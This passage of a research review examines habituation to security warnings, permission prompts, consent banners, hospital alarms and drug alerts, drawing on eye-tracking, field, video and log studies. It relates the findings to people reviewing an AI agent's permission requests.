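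Each of these experiments took place in a single session, so they could not show whether attention recovers overnight or whether people eventually get used to the changes. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reported a study that scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five days. (A sixteenth was left out of the analysis because the scanner malfunctioned.) Every day, each person saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated the severity of the warnings among them. Forty warnings appeared four times a day, twenty in the same form and twenty with a different variation each time. Some ordinary software images were new every day, which allowed the researchers to separate habituation from general tiredness.

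An eye tracker counted *fixations*, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The average fell 19%, from 9.1 fixations per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.31 with each repetition of an unchanging warning and by about 0.20 when the warning's appearance changed, so changing the appearance slowed the decline by roughly a third. Over the full five days, it slowed the decline by about a fifth.

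Attention partly recovered overnight, as habituation theory predicts. People made an average of 0.37 more fixations when they first saw a warning in the morning than when they had last seen it the day before. This was roughly half of the day's decline, which was about 0.76 fixations over three repetitions.

Vance and colleagues report this recovery as *d* = 0.233, where *d* is a difference in standard deviations. Dividing their average gain by its standard deviation gives only about 0.12. Both figures are small, and the recovery varied a great deal from one viewing to the next. The eye-tracking data also suggest that it shrank over the week, but the trend in the scans was not statistically significant. Attention to changing warnings recovered no better overnight than attention to unchanging ones, so the advantage of changing warnings came from a slower decline.

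### Three weeks of app permissions

In the first experiment, participants saw 160 security warnings a day in a scanner, far from normal conditions, and rated their severity, which doesn't show whether they would obey them. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on people's own Android phones. They recruited 134 students and analysed the 102 who completed at least half of the 15 weekdays. The students believed they were testing how people rank apps from an independent app store, but the researchers had built the store themselves.

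Each day the students chose three of ten unfamiliar apps to install and rank. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions prohibited any app that requested permission to charge purchases to a credit card, delete photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they started, and they risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

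The students saw an average of 4.74 permission screens a day, of which 37% contained a prohibited request. For 55 students, the screens always looked the same. For the other 47, the researchers prepared 16 variations and brought in a new set of four every four days. Both groups refused 87% of the prohibited requests at the start. After three weeks, the group with unchanging screens refused 55%, while the group with changing screens refused 76%.

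With these catch rates, the informativeness ratio of an approval was at most about 7.7 at the start. By the end, this ceiling had fallen to 2.2 for the unchanging screens and 4.2 for the changing ones. Prohibited requests were common, so the low-prevalence effect is unlikely to explain much of the fall.

In the researchers' statistical model, every ten additional screens reduced the odds of refusing a prohibited request by about 24% with the unchanging design and 11% with the changing one. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of a refusal, though this result was barely significant on a one-sided test.

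Habituation is not the only possible cause. Students may also have learned that the rule didn't matter, because nothing bad happened when they installed a prohibited app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that it was equally true for both groups. If the students had simply stopped believing in the danger, changing the screens' appearance should have made little difference, so the 21-point gap at the end supports habituation as part of the cause. The 11-point fall among students with changing screens could come from habituation to the changes, learning that nothing bad happened, or both.

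A changing design may also help for reasons other than novelty. A red background or a jiggling box can make a request seem more serious, and animation can briefly delay the reader. The experiment compared a combination of such changes with a plain screen, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from novelty alone. It also lasted only three weeks, which is too short to show what happens once people have seen every variation many times.

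### Habituation to warnings people have never seen

Most prompts on a computer or phone have nothing to do with security. In an online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification also paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to obey it. The effect was stronger when the two looked alike. The researchers attribute it to *generalization*, the spread of habituation from one stimulus to a similar one, rather than to fatigue.

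The same researchers later ran two field experiments and an fMRI study. In *The Fog of Warnings*, a journal article that shares its main title with the earlier paper, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) argue that generalization can happen even when people consciously know the difference between a notification and a warning. Giving warnings a distinctive look or requiring a different action to answer them reduced the effect.

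When a system uses one format for every request, people may be habituated to a dangerous request before they first see it. For example, an AI agent might ask a programmer for permission to delete a database in the same box it uses to ask about running tests. Using a different format only for rare, serious requests should help. Changing the look of every prompt at random would not, because the programmer still couldn't tell which ones matter.

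The new experiments extend the earlier findings but do not independently replicate them, because Anderson, Vance and Kirwan worked on all of these studies of computer warnings, from the first brain scans to the 2025 article. Agreement between separate laboratories would be stronger evidence, especially for how much changing the warnings helps.

### Looking at a request and judging it

Scans and eye trackers measure attention far more directly than click records do, but they measure only attention. Someone who fixates on a warning seven times instead of nine may be ignoring it, or may have recognised it sooner and needed less time to reach the right answer. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that a person can look less at a familiar warning and still obey it, having already decided what to do. A person can also look closely at a request and judge it badly.

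Each request in the app-store experiment had a right answer only because the researchers told students in advance which four permissions to refuse. The students therefore had to notice a phrase they had already learned, and by the third week those whose screens did not change were missing it almost half the time. A person who reviews an AI agent's commands usually has no such list and has to work out what each command would do before deciding whether to allow it.

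## Controlled experiments with security warnings and consent dialogs

An experimenter can test whether people who look less at a familiar dialog also miss something important in it by getting them used to the dialog and then changing its message. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid online workers 50 cents to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. A status line showed how many they had dismissed, which didn't matter for the task, and only the "yes" button worked. For most groups, the "no" button also began to work after 150 seconds, and the status line changed to an instruction to press it to finish the study early. The researchers counted how many people did so the first time this instruction appeared.

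Only 14% of people who saw a plain dialog noticed the instruction immediately. Printing the status line in yellow on black made almost no difference (15%). Between 44% and 74% noticed the instruction immediately when the dialog stopped them from pressing "yes" until they had waited, moved the mouse across the status line or retyped it.

Everyone in that experiment had already answered the dialog many times, so it could not show how much repetition had reduced their attention. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups who saw the new message much sooner. Bravo-Lillo's doctoral thesis, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014), gives detailed results from 2,567 people.

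| Design | Noticed after 1 exposure | Noticed after 20 | Noticed after 150 seconds (median exposures) | Seconds per dialog after 20 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 47% | 21% | 7% (192) | 1.2 |
| Yellow-on-black text | 51% | 14% | 12% (198) | 1.0 |
| Highlight that spreads to the text, with a delay | 83% | 60% | 44% (50) | 6.8 |
| Text that reappears gradually | 77% | 55% | 56% (48) | 7.0 |
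| Swiping the mouse across the text | 58% | 55% | 59% (76.5) | 3.9 |
| Retyping the text | 71% | 87% | 87% (24) | 12.9 |

With the plain dialog, the wording stayed the same, the instruction was easy to understand, and anyone who followed it could stop work early with full pay. Poor comprehension and the wish to finish therefore can't explain why fewer people noticed the instruction after more repetitions. Working at speed probably explains part of why people missed it, since more than half did so after a single exposure. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues call the decline threefold, which fits the change in the odds of noticing between 1 and 20 exposures, but the share of people who noticed fell by slightly more than half.

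### Waiting, swiping and typing

The two designs that made people wait worked best at first, but their advantage shrank with practice. Swiping was less effective at first but did not decline, and after 20 exposures it worked about as well as waiting and took little more than half the time. The median time to swipe fell from 39 seconds on the first exposure to 3.9 seconds after 20, so people got faster at the movement without paying less attention to the text. Automatization theory would predict an eventual decline, but a ten-minute session may be too short to show it.

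The rise with retyping is probably due more to boredom. Pressing "no" released people from a tedious task, and retyping was the most tedious version. Bravo-Lillo suggests that participants became more eager to escape as they grew tired of the task. In ordinary work, refusing a request often means more work, so retyping might work less well there.

In the earlier example, 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and each harmful one that gets through destroys two hours of work. After 20 exposures, swiping took 2.7 seconds longer than the plain dialog, and 34 percentage points more people noticed the message. If noticing were enough to prevent the harm, swiping would save an average of 2.5 seconds per request, about as much time as it adds. Retyping took 11.7 seconds longer than the plain dialog and would save 4.7 seconds, so it would be worth requiring on every request only if a harmful one destroyed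 at least about five hours of work.

### Noticing a danger and going ahead anyway

People can also notice the critical text and still make a bad decision. In another of the 2013 experiments, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, where 2,277 people saw an imitation Windows dialog asking to install software. The dialog listed the publisher as Microsoft for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others.

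With the plain dialog, 63% of participants installed the software from Microsoft and 61% installed it from the impostor. The informativeness ratio was about 1.04, so an observer could learn almost nothing from an approval about whether the software was safe. Each participant saw the dialog only once, so repetition during the experiment cannot have been the cause. Participants may have brought a habit from real installation dialogs, not known why a publisher's name matters, or just wanted to play the game and get paid.

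Making people retype the publisher's name cut the share who installed the impostor's software to 32%, while 60% still installed the genuine software. The ratio of genuine to impostor installations rose to about 1.8. But 23 of the 31 people who retyped the false name and installed anyway could later pick it out of a list, so most of them had paid attention to it. In pilot tests, people who noticed errors in the name and went ahead often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

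A long delay can look more successful than it is if a trial reports only how often people refuse dangerous requests. In a related experiment, a game requested access either to a harmless website cookie or to every file on the computer. With a plain dialog, 51% allowed access to every file. With an animated highlight and a ten-second delay, only 19% did, but approvals of the harmless request also fell, from 57% to 24%. The delay seems to have made people give up on the game more than it helped them tell the two requests apart. It produced no statistically significant improvement in telling them apart, and the two groups that faced it had fewer than 40 people each.

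### Habits learned from other dialogs

People can accept a dialog out of habit even if they have never seen it before. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and button labels that made clear the decision was voluntary each reduced consent. The more closely the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it.

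Most software will not run until its user accepts a licence agreement, so people get years of practice at accepting without reading. Participants had no such practice with the experimental dialog, so if they accepted it more often when it looked like a licence agreement, they must have been applying something they had learned from real ones. Böhme and Köpsell conclude that people had become habituated to dialogs that block them until they agree.

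It is less certain what people carried over from licence agreements. They might have clicked without reading, as habituation or automatization would predict. Or they might have read the dialog, recognised the style of a licence agreement and wrongly concluded that they had to accept. A more polite request or a clearer button could correct that misunderstanding of the wording even if people were no more attentive. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations because it changed the dialog's resemblance to a licence agreement by changing its wording.

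In the "fog of warnings" experiments by Vance and colleagues, habituation to harmless notifications carried over to a security warning. These experiments are useful because the researchers controlled what people saw beforehand. Böhme and Köpsell add evidence from a very large number of people using real software. Together, they make carry-over a well-supported explanation, although neither shows how much of everyday consent it accounts for.

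In the first experiment in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, an older journal article that went online again in 2025, most participants agreed to every request, seemingly by default. The article suggests that daily consent requests may have conditioned people to agree, overriding any effect of the manipulative designs being tested. This is plausible, but people who don't mind cookies would also agree to every request.

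### Wording, comprehension and the wish to carry on

Changing a few words in a dialog can affect decisions even when the amount of repetition stays the same. In the fake installation experiment, one version of the dialog had shorter answers ("install the software" and "cancel the installation") and moved the advice about trusting the publisher from the answer to the text above. Of the people who saw this version, 77% installed the genuine software and 48% installed the impostor's, an informativeness ratio of about 1.6. Yet they were no better at identifying the publisher afterwards than people who saw the ordinary version. Bravo-Lillo later varied the text in an experiment with 1,264 people. More of them installed the suspicious software when the dialog was longer, up to a point, and when the security advice came at the end.

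Many people also consent the first time they are asked without understanding what they have agreed to. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to evaluate a children's learning app. Each parent saw the app's privacy policy in one of six designs and then took a comprehension quiz. The designs ranged from ordinary text to versions with highlighting, explanations, enforced pauses or a timed slide recap. The slide recap produced the best results, but only 41.7% of the parents who saw it passed the quiz on their first attempt.

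In three of the designs, parents who scored below 80% had to review the policy and take the quiz again, and 66.4% of those who retook it improved. In the designs without this requirement, 97.3% of the parents who scored below 80% still consented. Earlier copies of the policy had not worn out these parents' attention, so showing it less often to reduce "consent fatigue" would have left them just as poorly informed. Some might have consented even if they had understood the policy, so the 97.3% is not a rate of wrong decisions.

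In *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues point out that people may choose whatever option lets them continue, especially if they don't understand the risk. Experts also dismiss warnings, but they do so because they understand them and consider them unimportant. A novice and an expert can both click through in a second, so a designer who sees only the click can't tell whether to explain the risk better, make the task less urgent or leave the dialog alone.

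### Asking only about unexpected requests

A phone could also ask for approval only when an app does something its user would not expect. A torch app that checks the phone's location in the background is more surprising than a map app that checks it while open on the screen. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) recorded how apps used protected data on 36 people's phones and then interviewed the participants. At least 80% of them wanted to block at least one request, and overall they considered more than a third of the requests invasive.

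Apps make permission requests far too often for a phone to ask the user about every one. Wijesekera and colleagues therefore tried to predict people's answers in a field study with 131 participants, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017). Their software used each person's past decisions and behaviour and the circumstances of the request, and was meant to prompt the user only when it was uncertain. Its predictions were correct 96.8% of the time, with about a quarter as many errors as existing phone systems.

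This approach should help with both habituation and the low-prevalence effect, since people would see fewer prompts and a larger share of them would deserve a refusal. The two studies did not test whether people read the rarer prompts more carefully. The accuracy figure measures agreement with people's decisions, so if some of those decisions were careless, the software would score higher for predicting them. A harmful request that looked routine might never reach the user.

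### Participants with nothing to lose

People in an experiment may ignore a warning because they assume the researchers won't let anything bad happen to them. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe an earlier banking study by Schechter and colleagues that gave people increasingly alarming signs that it was unsafe to continue. Two thirds of those playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. In another study, many people who ignored a browser warning attributed their behaviour to being in a laboratory. Experiments without real stakes can therefore greatly exaggerate how often people ignore warnings, although a third of people with their own passwords at risk is still a lot.

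The fake game website was an attempt to deal with this objection. People used their own computers and had been told that the site had nothing to do with the university, so installing the software should have seemed like a real risk. But each person could be shown the security dialog only once, because people who keep seeing it will guess what the study is about. To test repetition, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had to use a meaningless dialog instead, which left people with very little to lose. They therefore have no evidence on how people respond to repeated dialogs when the threat is realistic.

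Field experiments can combine repetition with real consequences. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had 563 people install a browser extension that displayed cookie banners and, where technically possible, applied their choices on the websites they visited. The extension recorded their decisions on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of ordinary browsing. With a neutral design, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% during their own browsing. They closed the banner without making a choice 8% of the time on the assigned sites and 22% during their own browsing. More than half (52.2%) thought closing the banner rejected cookies, though most American websites treat it as acceptance.

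Moving "accept all" behind an extra click reduced acceptance by 43 percentage points during ordinary browsing, and most of those people closed the banner instead. Putting "accept all" at the top raised acceptance by only about 4 points. This small effect suggests that people weren't pressing the top button by reflex, although the order of the buttons varied from site to site, so they had little chance to learn a fixed movement.

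The experiment also tested repetition directly by showing half the participants a banner at most once every 10 minutes during the week and the other half at most once every 60 minutes. Farronato and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the two groups accepted cookies or closed the banner. This finding tempers the laboratory results, but the groups' exposure to banners differed less than the time limits suggest. Banners appeared on 53% of the websites that the first group visited and 30% of those that the second group visited, and the researchers acknowledge that this gap may have been too small to reveal an effect.

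None of the banners contained a hidden danger that an attentive person would have refused. Someone who wants cookies will accept them whether or not they read the banner, so their choices can stay the same even if they stop paying attention.

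## Usage records from hospitals and web browsers

Hospital monitors, prescribing software and web browsers record how people respond to warnings during ordinary work, when their own patients or computers are at risk and some of the warnings concern real dangers. Few of the experiments with dialogs could reproduce those conditions. But a log entry for a late response or a dismissed warning doesn't show whether the person made a mistake. Finding out requires examining individual cases, which several hospital teams have done.

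### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most only displayed a message on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two of these patients for twelve hours would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

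Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 audible alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. Ordinary movement, such as brushing one's teeth, can make a heart tracing look like a lethal rhythm. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which is usually fatal without treatment, to 97% for one type of slow heartbeat. One patient with a faint signal on most of the monitor's leads accounted for 45% of the alarms, which makes the overall figure less representative. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the alarms from other patients were false too.

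True alarms often needed no action either. The monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast rhythm, and 502 of them were true. Of those, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Roughly 1 in 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms therefore signaled a sustained emergency.

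Staff could have prevented some of the alarms. One patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days because a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate slightly above the standard limit kept triggering it. The nurse could have raised the limit and silenced the rhythm alarm, but did neither.

High alarm counts also occur in poorer countries and with newer equipment. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms from a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A brief alarm may be real, but it has often stopped before a nurse could reach the bed.

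### Nurses' response times on video

Alarm counts don't measure how nurses respond. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia put cameras in patients' rooms to find out whether a run of nonactionable alarms makes nurses slower to respond to the next one. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. The cameras recorded five to seven synchronized views of the patient, the monitor and the staff. The researchers measured response time from the start of an audible alarm until a clinical staff member entered the room or looked at the central monitoring station.

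Reviewers classed an alarm as actionable if it was accurate and led to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. They also included accurate alarms that warranted treatment but stopped before any staff member saw the problem. In a test on 883 alarms, two reviewers agreed on this classification 99.7% of the time.

The team's pilot study, published in 2015, covered 40 patients, 210 hours and about 5,000 alarms. According to ECRI, a nonprofit focused on medical technology safety, 99.0% of the alarms on general wards and 86.7% of those for intensive care patients with heart and lung failure needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when a patient's monitor had produced many such alarms in the previous two hours. Bonafide considered this a good first step but cautioned that researchers would need to consider other variables.

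A larger study, published in 2017, recorded 100 children and 38 nurses on one medical unit for 551 hours. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or 1 in 235. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Other circumstances had large effects. The figures below are adjusted medians for alarms that sounded while the nurse was out of the room.

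| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse assigned to one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two patients |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with more experience |
| Patient under the complex care service | 5.3 minutes | 11.1 minutes for other patients |
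| Patient with an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes without one |
| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |

Nurses took much less than ten minutes to reach the important alarms. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, puts the average response to actionable alarms at under one minute. The true average may be slightly longer, because an alarm could count as actionable when a nurse arrived and treated the patient, and a nurse who arrived late may have found nothing left to treat. Including problems that nobody saw should have removed most of this bias, but 50 alarms is still a small sample.

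Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. The pattern resembles rational neglect, in which people respond when the expected benefit outweighs what they give up. An earlier genuine alarm makes the next one more likely to be genuine. A parent at the bedside can call for help, which reduces the expected harm from a late response. A nurse with only one patient gives up less by checking an alarm.

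Experienced nurses took twice as long as new ones to respond to alarms, perhaps because they had become habituated over the years or because they knew better which alarms could wait. Tiredness may also contribute, since responses at the hospital became slightly slower with each hour of a shift.

The pilot and the larger study can both be right, because the pilot included intensive care patients and the larger study adjusted for more differences between nurses and patients. A nurse who has heard thousands of nonactionable alarms may also have become so unresponsive that another two hours of them make no measurable difference. The larger study is therefore good evidence against alarm fatigue building up strongly within a shift on that unit, but it can't rule out a decline in responsiveness over months or years.

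*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that nobody has established how strongly the number of alarms affects alarm fatigue, and that researchers don't agree on how to measure it. A German survey of 70 intensive care nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The sample was small, and nurses may not notice a decline in their own responses.

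### Reminders and drug alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts in prescribing software and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff overrode 95% of them, with no reason recorded in 37.7% of cases. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts for every medicine ordered.

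Many researchers attribute high override rates to "alert fatigue", but the term covers more than one process. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Under *cognitive overload*, clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort through, so they miss useful alerts among the useless ones. Under *desensitization*, which is essentially habituation, they respond less and less to an alert as they keep seeing it. A hospital with an overload problem should remove uninformative alerts, while one with a desensitization problem might do better to change how its alerts look.

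The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders on matters such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall further.

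Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. This is a relative fall, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. About a quarter of reminders were repeats that the same clinician had already received about the same patient within the year, and acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in this share. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference.

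Ancker and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of overload caused by complicated work and uninformative alerts rather than by a heavy caseload. But they compared clinicians with one another, and did not test what happens when the same clinician starts to receive more reminders. Overriding reminders may itself cause repeats, because software may show a vaccination reminder again at the next visit if the patient still hasn't had the vaccine. Low acceptance could therefore cause some of the repetition.

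A clinician's first decision strongly predicted later ones. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% for those who first accepted it. The click records would look the same whether clinicians who kept overriding a reminder had stopped reading it or remembered a good reason for refusing it.

To test desensitization, the researchers tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, which recommended flu vaccination for people over 65. It probably fell because patients who came later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

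This is weaker evidence against habituation than it appears. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so a new one arrived among thousands of others in a familiar format. Vance and colleagues' "fog of warnings" experiments suggest that habituation can spread to a warning people have never seen. If that happened here, acceptance would have started low, with little room to fall. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy exposure may have hidden both overload and desensitization.

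Poor timing could also have kept acceptance low from the start, since these reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts at that moment because they had opened the record for another reason.

Acceptance of other alerts has fallen in some cases and held steady in others. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study of alerts that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, as desensitization would predict. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes an alert for patients whose genes may slow their breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers accepted it 60% of the time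 in both 2020 and 2024, and never more than 66% in between.

That alert appeared only 2,361 times in five years, so most prescribers probably saw it too seldom to become habituated. They also seem to have distinguished between patients. According to the study's figures, they accepted the alert 40% of the time if the patient had previously had a drug of this kind and 96% of the time if not. A reflexive response would not have varied so much between patients, although some prescribers may have been renewing old prescriptions without much thought.

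### When an override is the right decision

A drug alert can be medically correct but irrelevant to the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) examined 1,799 drug alerts for 160 patients at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. The hospital had already customized its software and turned off 12 of the 19 types of check. Pharmacists assessed the 647 alerts that the software rated severe or that warned of duplicate prescriptions. They found that 535 were medically correct but only 105 were relevant to the particular patient. For example, a correct warning that two drugs together can raise potassium to a dangerous level isn't relevant to a patient whose potassium is normal.

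A perfect doctor would therefore have dismissed 542 of the 647 alerts, an override rate of 84%. A doctor with a 90% rate would have dismissed 582, including at least 40 of the 105 relevant alerts and possibly all of them. A hospital manager who saw only the 90% rate could not tell whether this doctor had caught more than half of the real problems or none.

The alerts also missed most of what the pharmacists considered worth changing. Of the pharmacists' 244 interventions, 158 were not prompted by an alert. A doctor who assumes a prescription is safe because no alert appeared could therefore do more harm than one who dismisses too many alerts. Ward staff accepted 92% of the pharmacists' interventions, so they were willing to change a prescription when somebody had first screened out the irrelevant warnings.

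Across the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For drug interactions alone, it ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within each study usually agreed, so much of this variation must come from differences in the software, the patients and the criteria for an appropriate override.

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), reviewers examined 496 drug-interaction overrides by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Even in this group, 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate. This is more surprising because the researchers had already screened the alerts to limit unimportant ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) found that only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

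Alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys provide a counterexample. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), reviewers judged only 29.4% of 289 overrides appropriate. Prescribers who received more than 20 of these alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who received fewer. Habituation would predict this difference, but prescribers who receive many kidney alerts may also treat different kinds of patients. Twenty alerts in three years is also far fewer than the thousands of reminders Ancker's clinicians received, so repetition of this alert is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

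Some overrides postpone a decision rather than reject the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 59.6% of the time. In nearly nine out of ten overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These are sensible plans, especially since a single blood pressure reading can be misleading. But the doctors had to choose a reason from a list, and a busy doctor could pick whichever was quickest to click.

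### Evidence of harm to patients

Overrides matter most if they injure patients, but few studies have measured this. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined adverse drug events, meaning injuries caused by medicines. All five reported more of these events when the overrides were inappropriate. This suggests that some dismissed alerts contained information that could have protected a patient. It does not show how many doctors had stopped reading the alerts, since a doctor can read an alert carefully and still make a bad decision. Sicker patients may also receive more drugs, trigger more alerts and suffer more adverse events, whatever the doctor does.

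Evidence about bedside alarms consists mainly of individual deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit could recall hearing. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021), the Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have also attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue. These cases show that patients can die when staff miss alarms, but not how often this happens. Failing to remember an alarm is also only indirect evidence of habituation, because staff may have been out of earshot or busy with an emergency elsewhere.

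Newer monitoring equipment has not removed the risk. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some hospitals disabled or avoided alarms because of earlier experience with alarm fatigue. These findings make harm plausible but don't show how many patients were injured. Hospitals have tried to reduce the risk by removing or ranking alerts and by adding "hard stops" that doctors can't simply click past.

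### Browser warnings in 2013

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox to measure how people responded to about 25.4 million security warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. The *click-through rate*, another name for the override rate, varied widely, although many security experts at the time believed that people ignored such warnings almost regardless of the danger.

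| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may be a trick to steal information | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error: the browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users turned back most of the time for five of the six warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were nearly always correct, while many certificate errors came from legitimate sites with faulty settings. People were thus more likely to heed the more accurate kinds of warning, though malware warnings may also sound more frightening than certificate warnings.

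The 37-percentage-point gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings is harder to interpret, partly because Chrome showed the warning on every visit, while Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site and did not show the warning there again. Akhawe and Felt describe a user who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. That user's click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites completely when their certificates failed, which removed cases where users would probably have turned back. This blocking could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

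Extra clicks were probably not the main reason fewer people proceeded past certificate warnings in Firefox than in Chrome, although Firefox required three clicks and Chrome only one. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, yet more people proceeded in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and then click as many times as they need to. If so, adding a second "are you sure?" button to a permission prompt would do little to make people reconsider.

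The records also contain some evidence of habituation. In Chrome, untrusted issuers caused 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of them. Expired certificates caused 17.6%, and users clicked through 57.4% of those. About half of responses to untrusted-issuer warnings came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. They also suggest that the click-through rates may differ because an expired certificate surprises people who have used the site without trouble, whereas a site with an untrusted issuer produces the same error on every visit.

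Some people who proceeded were paying attention. Firefox's final confirmation had a pre-ticked box for remembering the decision permanently, and users unticked it 21.3% of the time, allowing access once without giving a standing permission. But few users looked for more information. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

People in this study had little chance to tire of the warnings. Chrome recorded 16.7 million certificate warnings on about 4.5 million installations in just over a month, an average of fewer than four each. A programmer who manually reviews an AI agent's actions may answer more prompts than that in an hour. The study refutes the idea that people ignore every warning, but it can't show how they would respond to the hundredth warning in a day.

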